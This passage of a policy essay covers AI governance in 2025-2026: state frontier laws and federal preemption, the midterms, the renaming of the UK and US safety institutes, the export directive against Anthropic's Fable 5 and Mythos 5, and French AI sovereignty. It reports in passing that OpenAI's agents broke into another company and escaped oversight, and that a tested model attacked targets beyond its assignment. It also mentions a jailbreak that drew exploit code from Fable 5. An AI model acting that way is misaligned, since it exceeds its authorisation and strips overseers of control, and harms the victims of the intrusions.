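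Another objection is that a country that wins the race may still be unable to control its AI. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, an American company near the front of the race, broke into Hugging Face, and the company's lead didn't help it keep them under control. The best reply is that someone will face this problem first, and it had better be a country with strong research and a free press. That is a decent argument for American leadership, but it also supports spending heavily on the control research in the Action Plan, and it gives no reason to oppose incident reporting.

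To support his claim that the leader sets the terms, Vance cited the cheap surveillance and telecoms equipment that authoritarian states export. A country that installs it depends on the supplier for years, and the same could be true of AI. But a big market can also set terms, as Vance's complaints about Europe imply. The EU has fewer leading technology companies than the United States, yet by his own account its laws force American firms to change how they operate. His partial answer was that companies can leave and that Washington would push back. Foreign governments that hear this, however, may decide they need their own technology, which would leave the United States less able to set terms than he hoped.

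### Existing law and the states

Vance barely argued that existing law is enough. The idea is clearer in Trump's order, where he takes credit for updating existing federal frameworks and asks the FTC to apply its old ban on deceptive practices to AI models. Relying on existing law often makes sense for everyday harms. Fraud and employment discrimination, for example, are illegal whether or not they involve AI.

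The argument that existing laws are enough is less convincing for frontier risks. Most of these laws work only after somebody has suffered harm and can show who caused it, and they don't require developers to disclose dangerous test results beforehand. When the administration worried about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to issue a directive on access to them instead of relying on these laws. Supporters could say this proves new laws are unnecessary, because the government acted when it needed to. But a directive depends on officials noticing the problem and choosing to act, and developers can't plan around it.

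Several states went ahead with their own AI laws. California passed SB 53 in 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

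Utah is the most revealing case because Republicans were on both sides. State representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google salesman, wrote HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill passed a state House committee without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

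This went further than some of Trump's allies wanted. The America First Policy Institute, which supports his order, asks for a federal framework that distinguishes protections "such as child safety and transparency" from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Fiefia's bill covered transparency and child safety, and had little in common with Colorado's law.

He still won his Republican primary in Utah in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many things affect a local primary. The same month, he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Their opposition shows that many people in Trump's own party remain unconvinced by the federal case, but it doesn't prove the case wrong, since state politicians have an interest in keeping their own powers.

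The frontier bills are also more alike than talk of "50 discordant" standards suggests. Utah's proposal and California's law share the 10^26 threshold, and both rely on published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Schruers's worry that states will define AI products differently is still fair, but the laws on catastrophic risk are so far the weakest example of it.

### Large firms and their motives

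Vance said in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would help the public or the incumbent. That is sensible advice, and the events of 2026 seem at first to support his suspicion. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Public First, a political group that Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei helped to fund, spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections supporting candidates who favour stricter rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

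But industry donors gave at least as much to the other side. Leading the Future, a rival network that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Brockman had also donated $25 million to Leading the Future, and cancelled a second gift of the same size after many of his employees objected. If regulation mainly protected the big companies, their leaders and investors would presumably not spend so much to prevent it.

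Someone suspicious of the companies can adapt the argument. A large developer may want a weak national law because it would displace stronger state laws, and could call for "regulation" for that reason. Proposals therefore have to be judged by their contents. A costly licence for every developer would protect incumbents, whereas duties that begin at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue fall on the incumbents themselves. OpenAI also made its request after its own agents had attacked another company, which gave it a reason to want rules, or at least to be seen wanting them, unrelated to shutting out start-ups.

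### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. AI was a campaign issue. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But the result was not clearly a vote for AI safety. Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the swing to the war with Iran and the cost of living, and many of the complaints about AI concerned data centres rather than dangerous models.

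The candidates' results were also mixed. Public First supported 17 candidates, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future supported 48, of whom 41 won, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won a House seat. So did Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's, lost his primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

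Wiener wants a strong federal AI regulator, compulsory testing and audits, and a requirement that developers build in a kill switch. He opposes broad pre-emption. He told MIT Technology Review that he was only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

He is cautious because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump can veto whatever passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Trump told Politico that he didn't want to spend two years "vetoing everything", according to Long Beach Post's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026), but he still threatened to use the veto. The new Congress does not meet until 3 January 2027, so the election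 changed no federal AI law in 2026.

The main House bill on AI has already changed. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

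On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline that would turn this ban into a floor. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Politico reported that she also wanted disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. A floor would give EPIC and Fiefia much of what they have asked for. It would not give Schruers the single national standard he wants unless Congress set the floor so high that states saw no reason to add to it.

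States may well act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships and now hold 30, and they took full control of six more state governments. Florida's Republican governor-elect, Byron Donalds, backed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. California, which has gone furthest in regulating AI, could become more cautious. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on its legislative races, and almost all of their favoured candidates won, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's* (2026). A Meta-funded committee openly sought members receptive to "AI innovation", while the two biggest spenders denied having any particular issue in mind. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill next session.

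## Safety recast as national security in Britain and the United States

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name that June. Both governments kept testing frontier models but narrowed the list of harms they officially tested for. A year later, American officials used national security law to cut off access to two commercial models.

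### The harms that count as security

AI security is the part of AI safety that concerns threats to the state and to public security. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the threats Kyle meant: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. The institute would work with the defence ministry's scientists and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, but it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

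The harms Kyle kept on the list all involve a culprit, such as a terrorist, a hacker or a fraudster, whom the police or the intelligence services can pursue. Bias, which he removed, often has no such culprit, because the organisation using the system may not know that it discriminates. Severity doesn't explain his choice, since a biased system that wrongly rejects thousands of benefit claims does more harm than a single fraud.

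The American list is similar. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI must also look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, so its security work covers propaganda from a Chinese model but not the same slant in an American one.

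Britain's AI Security Institute still studies loss of control, although this definition should exclude it because it involves no culprit. Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and said the country must not ignore them, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it measured how often the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked to, which is a question about control. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", without limiting these to security risks.

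The word "demonstrable" is the obstacle to adding loss of control to CAISI's list. In June 2025 an official could reasonably have left it out as a forecast. That became much harder to justify after July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company. The words "such as" mean that CAISI could add loss of control to the list, but it doesn't have to.

### What changed at the institutes

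Kyle's official reason for the new name was partly economic. His statement to both Houses (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) describes the government's plans for growth through AI and says none of this is possible unless Britain can mitigate the risks. He told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus (Kyle, 2025), and said in the press release that its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

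If they were right, the institute gave up little, because bias had never been central to its work. But then it is odd that the government specifically announced that the institute would not work on bias. The announcement came days after Vance's speech, and ministers may have had an American audience in mind, though none said so.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute connected the new name with Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement and saw a shift away from safety, according to UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology. The AI Now Institute, an American research body, objected to the partnership with defence scientists. It argued that frontier models have security weaknesses, so using them for military purposes could endanger national security.

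Lutnick gave a more combative reason in the United States, complaining in the Department of Commerce statement that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He promised that CAISI would hold AI systems to "our national security standards", and made it the industry's main point of contact in government, with testing under voluntary agreements. CAISI also has to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is a strange task for a body that tests models and could make foreign institutes warier of sharing their findings with it.

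Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao has the better case on the mandate, which Lutnick plainly rewrote, but the evidence on access to models favours the group's view. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had been working with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so the work began under Biden and continued after the renaming. By then CAISI had agreements with the major developers and had examined models with their safeguards removed.

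The British institute also kept its access to models before release. Anthropic says the institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. Budgets and staffing are harder to compare because neither government published figures for them when it renamed its institute, though Britain did announce an additional team to work on criminal misuse.

The international network of these institutes dropped "safety" from its name later. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". Governments that disagree about which risks matter can still compare measurement methods. However, the network has no models of its own to test, so it depends on the access each national institute negotiates.

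### An order that kept testing voluntary

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials would also help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, would use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones qualified.

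The threshold depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even though biosecurity is on CAISI's list. Trump also included a clause barring agencies from reading the framework as authority to require licences for new models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year", according to Newsday.

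### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The National Law Review's *AI Company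 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through others, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that it understood the real trigger to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible reason, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account came from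 a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the result unremarkable. It reported that in its own tests several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. One of them, Kimi K2.7, came from a Chinese company, so this ability was already available in China. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object in principle to the government blocking dangerous releases, but wanted a statute to set out the process. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company that weekend.

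These claims come from a company defending its main product, though the outside experts give them some weight. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. That history makes it reasonable to ask whether another company would have received the same letter, but there is no proof that it explains the directive.

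On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after the Commerce Department had assessed the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on the release of these and future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found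 both "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see what finding about Fable 5's safeguards could have justified the directive.

### Safety measure or export control

The directive took the form of an export control, but it may have been invalid, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has in effect exported it to that person's country. But Fable 5 users send prompts and receive answers, never the model's weights or code. This resembles cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has traditionally treated as a service outside these rules.

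Commerce could reply that access to a model eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules exclude that version from this kind of export. Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in particular countries, but applied it to every foreign national.

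In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and the public as required. A private company sued on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no review by other agencies had taken place or been necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

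The episode's end looks more like a product recall, since officials acted on a report of a faulty safeguard and relented after the company repaired it. If officials had worried only about foreign armies, the obvious remedy would have been a nationality check, but neither Lutnick's reported terms nor Anthropic's commitments include one. The new classifier screens Americans and foreigners alike. The directive was therefore a safety measure that officials improvised from an export law. It was badly aimed, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy can, and it took a useful tool away from people defending networks.

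Hoefer thinks the more important question is how officials decide that a model needs controlling. They could ask whether it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. That was Anthropic's test, and it would keep controls rare. Or they could act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even if other available models have it too. This is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. The best argument for it is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. This is a strong argument for controlling open-weight models, but a weaker one for a model that runs only on servers its developer controls or rents, as Anthropic showed by switching Fable 5 off in an evening. CAISI can already do the testing under either approach, but Hoefer finds that there is no published standard connecting test results to restrictions.

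Kessler told Congress that he expects more rules on frontier releases. He also said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in Trump's order, according to S&P Global. Developers may therefore not regard the route as entirely voluntary. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

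### American policy in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

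The external auditor is the most promising part, because under the Seoul commitments each company set its own thresholds and largely judged itself against them. But if each company still writes the standard it is audited against, a clean audit may mean only that the company followed undemanding rules.

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). An intelligence chief is a natural choice for a government that sees AI risk as a threat from foreign adversaries, but a less obvious one for dealing with incidents like the July attack, in which an American company lost track of its own agents.

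The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. When he calls the United States the world leader in SI, he means AI in general. The name is confusing because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability.

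Trump's remarks about regulation changed more than his policy did. In September he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, and he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that after the midterms he told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. In the same interview he claimed that China has no guardrails, according to the Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*, although China has binding rules on AI. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of SI.

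These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump means guardrails that he controls. An accord without legal force and a private letter from the commerce secretary both leave the decision with his administration, whereas a statute would bind his officials as well as the companies. The *60 Minutes* remark may still matter to Democrats in the new Congress, who will need his signature on any AI bill unless they can override a veto. But he named no safeguard he would accept.

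### Britain without a frontier AI bill

Britain has the better-known institute but no law on frontier models. In July 2025 ministers still described legislation as an ambition. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

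A human rights committee's concerns include discrimination and free expression, which Kyle had told the institute to leave alone, so a comprehensive law could cover harms that the security framing excludes. But it could take longer to pass than a short bill requiring the largest developers to submit models for testing, because it would affect far more businesses. Until a law passes, the institute relies on developers' goodwill.

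Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has moved the institute closer to the centre of government. In July he broke up the technology department and transferred AI policy and the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that he also created an AI taskforce to pursue growth opportunities. Two departments now oversee Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in domestic companies, according to the business magazine Raconteur. The institute may gain influence from being near the prime minister, but it will have to compete for his attention with people whose job is to promote growth.

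Burnham has also offered to act as a broker on AI ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and Britain signed the 2026 Paris Call in November. He can offer the institute's experience of testing frontier models, which few governments can match. But he would be asking other governments to accept commitments that Britain has not yet written into its own law.

### The price of calling it security

The best argument for the security framing is that testing survived under an administration whose vice-president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Lutnick kept the American institute when he could have closed it, and a year later its researchers were examining the safeguards on one of the world's most capable models. An official who distrusts talk of AI safety can still want to know whether a model helps someone attack a power station, and much of the testing is the same under either name.

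It is unclear how much the new name helped the institute survive. Lawmakers from both parties and many companies supported it, so it might have survived as a safety institute. Warner's complaint also suggests that the administration lost time before it rebuilt testing arrangements.

The national security framing has clearer drawbacks where it determines what officials look for. Trump's June order selects models by their cyber ability, and Lutnick's directive concerned which outsiders could use them. Officials could have enforced both measures perfectly and still missed the July attack, which began inside OpenAI's own tests. Britain shows that a security institute can study loss of control if ministers want it to. But both countries' institutes have dropped everyday harms such as bias, and neither government has assigned that work to another testing body of similar standing.

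The restrictions also hurt allies. American rules define a foreign national as almost anyone who is not a citizen or lawful resident, so Lutnick's directive applied equally to a British hospital's security team and a Russian intelligence officer. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5 only weeks before. Axios reports that the sudden loss of the models created uncertainty among allies and weakened their cyber capabilities. When Commerce first eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations and their foreign employees, but partners abroad were still waiting at the end of June.

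Secrecy adds to both problems. The National Security Agency's tests are classified, and the public saw Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg published it. It is sensible to keep details of how a model breaks into a network secret, since they would help attackers, but a rule that connects test results to restrictions doesn't need to be secret. If Commerce published such a rule and exempted close allies from controls aimed at adversaries, it could still treat AI safety as a national security matter and remove much of the harm that the June directive did.

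## Technological sovereignty in France and among US partners

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to use and govern a technology without another state being able to cut off its access. Before June 2026, most American allies could treat losing access to AI as a remote risk. Then Lutnick's directive led Anthropic to switch off two of its models in one evening, and customers everywhere, including those in allied countries, lost access to them.

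A government can seek technological sovereignty by owning the chips, computing power and models it needs. Or it can buy them from a supplier it trusts, while keeping its data at home and deciding for itself how to use the systems. France leans towards owning them, while the United States wants other countries to buy them.

### Owning and buying

Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) quotes supporters of two views of sovereignty. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that "France must have its own tools". Ana Paula Assis, a senior vice president at IBM, said that sovereignty means "having control where it matters — not where the technology is from". Her view suits an American company with European customers, but it has some merit. A bank that can move its work to another provider within a week may have more practical control than a ministry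 tied to a poor domestic product.

No European country owns all the technology it needs for AI. Gerut (2026), in *‘Getting control where we can’*, notes that sovereign AI is supposed to keep models, data and computing power at home, but the chips still have to come from abroad. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a joint report with the Centre for European Policy Studies. That report concluded that most countries can't own every layer of the technology and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, finds several suppliers, and insists on common standards so that it can switch between them.

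Losing access to American AI models would do harm sooner than losing access to new American chips. A model that runs on an American company's servers could become unavailable the same day. If Washington stopped chip exports, chips already installed in a French data centre would keep working, and the damage would build up over years as they aged. Owning models and data centres is therefore useful even without a domestic chip supply, though it provides time to adapt more than independence.

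### France's plan in 2025

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) told the Paris summit on 10 February 2025 that French and foreign companies were committing €109 billion of private investment. His main selling point was electricity. France gets more than 75% of its power from nuclear plants, he said, and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. Officials had also identified 35 sites for data centres. He told the investors "Plug, baby, plug", replying to Trump's "drill, baby, drill". He also urged European companies to buy European, arguing that Americans, Chinese and Indians already prefer a good product made at home.

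Piquard's *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés* reports that Macron called the €109 billion France's equivalent of Stargate, the American data-centre project. The two are comparable only relative to the size of each economy, because Stargate's announced total was at least $500 billion, according to the Tunisian business magazine Managers.

Much of the investment pledged in France was foreign. MGX, a fund from the United Arab Emirates, made one of the pledges after Macron negotiated personally with the country's president. In the Assemblée nationale record *Souveraineté en matière d’intelligence artificielle*, the opposition deputy Aurélien Lopez-Liguori accused Macron of begging Emiratis and Canadians for the €109 billion. He exaggerated, since French companies, including the AI developer Mistral, were also building. But a data centre owned by a foreign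 fund is an odd basis for independence. France gets jobs and has jurisdiction over the building, but the owner decides whom to serve and when to sell.

By June 2026 the results were uneven, according to Bloomberg's *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). The planned capacity of the MGX project had doubled to 3 gigawatts. Fluidstack, a cloud-computing start-up, had pledged €10 billion for a supercomputing site and then abandoned the project. Japan's SoftBank had promised as much as €75 billion, but it was unclear whether the company could finance all its AI commitments. Its three sites in northern France would need nearly twice the output of the country's most modern nuclear plant, so France's spare electricity may support fewer data centers than Macron suggested.

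Bloomberg gives no total for what investors have spent or built. NVIDIA, the American company supplying the chips, wrote in June 2026 that French infrastructure was "coming online", citing a 44-megawatt data centre that Mistral was building. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, yet its example has only about 1.5% of the capacity planned for the MGX project. The €109 billion is best read as what investors intend to spend.

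The French plan centres on Mistral, which former Google and Meta scientists founded in 2023. Macron has pressed France's largest companies to partner with it. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, bought 11% of Mistral for €1.3 billion, valuing it at about €11.7 billion, according to Associated Press' *ASML invests $1.5B in French AI startup Mistral, forming European tech alliance* (2025). Mistral has struggled to keep up with American and Chinese rivals, according to the same report.

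Even Mistral depends on the United States. Nvidia is one of its investors and planned to supply 18,000 chips for the first phase of Mistral's computing platform. Bloomberg's *Europe Seeks AI Independence to Avoid Tech ‘Colony’* (2025) describes how Macron celebrated that deal in June 2025 at an Élysée dinner for Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. ASML is perhaps Europe's strongest source of leverage in bargaining over chips, but it is not free to choose its customers, because the US government has stopped it from selling its most advanced machines to China.

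France also supports open models, as did the other signatories of the Paris statement. Openness helps a country that is behind in AI, because outside developers improve its open-weight models for free and customers who have downloaded them don't have to worry about losing access. At the summit, Macron extended the case for openness to all countries, asking for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet", according to Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025).

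In his closing speech on 11 February, Macron asked for rules as well as speed. The Greek news site Insider.gr reports that he called for international governance of AI and for rules to protect privacy and creative work and prevent the use of AI for mass control. He warned that without trust, AI would divide the world. The evening before, he had promised investors fast-track procedures like those France used to rebuild Notre-Dame.

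These promises are compatible, because a government can approve a data centre quickly and still restrict what people do with the models that run there. But the rules Macron described mostly concerned everyday harms. CSIS noted that when he set out a European model for AI on 10 February, he focused on intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children rather than safety or fundamental rights. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, from a UN platform, says the summit approached security through tools rather than rules. In 2025 France wanted sovereignty mainly for economic and political reasons.

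### The June cut in access and the Évian summit

Until the directive of 12 June 2026, France's case for technological sovereignty had lacked an example. A French hospital could have done nothing to avoid losing access under the directive. The telecoms company Orange told Reuters that Europe needed an AI service "that will never be switched off on a whim". The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

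The episode was also limited, since it lasted less than three weeks and American customers had lost Fable 5 too. But Americans had members of Congress who could demand answers, which foreign governments could only request.

Sovereignty also costs money every year, whether or not anyone cuts off access. Karine Brunet, chief operating officer of the French consultancy Capgemini, told Reuters that European cloud services can cost up to 40% more than the alternatives. The extra expense may be worthwhile for an agency that defends a power grid, but a small manufacturer could probably protect itself more cheaply by arranging a second supplier.

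Macron hosted the G7 at Évian from 15 to 17 June, days after the cut. KSAT, an American television station, reports that he thought it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist". He apparently didn't object to a government restricting a dangerous model, only to the restriction depending on the user's nationality.

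He then made what he called a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. His strongest argument was that American companies would lose value if customers feared that Washington could switch off their products at any moment. He also announced more French funding for AI, in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, was gentler. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best ones, according to Japan Today.

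The leaders discussed but did not agree on a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models, particularly for cyberdefence. Their joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron predicted progress on access within weeks. Lutnick lifted the controls about two weeks later, but on terms that did not guarantee allies access, and there is little sign that Macron's plea changed the outcome.

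Lifting one directive doesn't stop the Commerce Department from issuing another. A trusted partners scheme with published criteria would have given France something to rely on if that happened.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Évian gathering that the G7 should aim to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. Gomez would benefit from such a policy, but his point is good for any ally, because losing access to the best model matters less if the next best comes from another friendly country.

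### A shared open model

No country of France's size has matched the spending of the largest American companies, so French officials have looked for partners. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others published a plan for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. They warned that countries without their own models or computing hardware would "have to choose between dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). On 2 September 2026, France and the Netherlands asked for European action on "frontier AI model development and access", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026).

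Three weeks later Macron took the idea to the UN General Assembly. According to Min (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, he proposed that states pool investment and computing power to build an open frontier model, arguing that nobody wants to be the vassal of a great power. Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI in the same day's debate, but Macron's proposal didn't need American consent.

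Publishing the model's weights solves a political problem for such a project. If France trained the model and kept the weights, its partners would depend on Paris instead of Washington. Publication would give every partner a copy that nobody could withdraw. The partners would still need to agree on who pays, where to put the computers and who decides when a model is ready, and they would probably train it on American chips.

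Some supporters of openness doubt that governments need a frontier model. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues that models of similar ability are becoming commodities, so for most public services the product built around the model matters more than the model. It recommends that countries share an open set of tools and invest in good local data. This advice is sensible for a tax office or a school, but less helpful in cyberdefence, where a defender with the second-best model may miss flaws that an attacker with the best one can find. The governments at Évian wanted access to Mythos for this reason.

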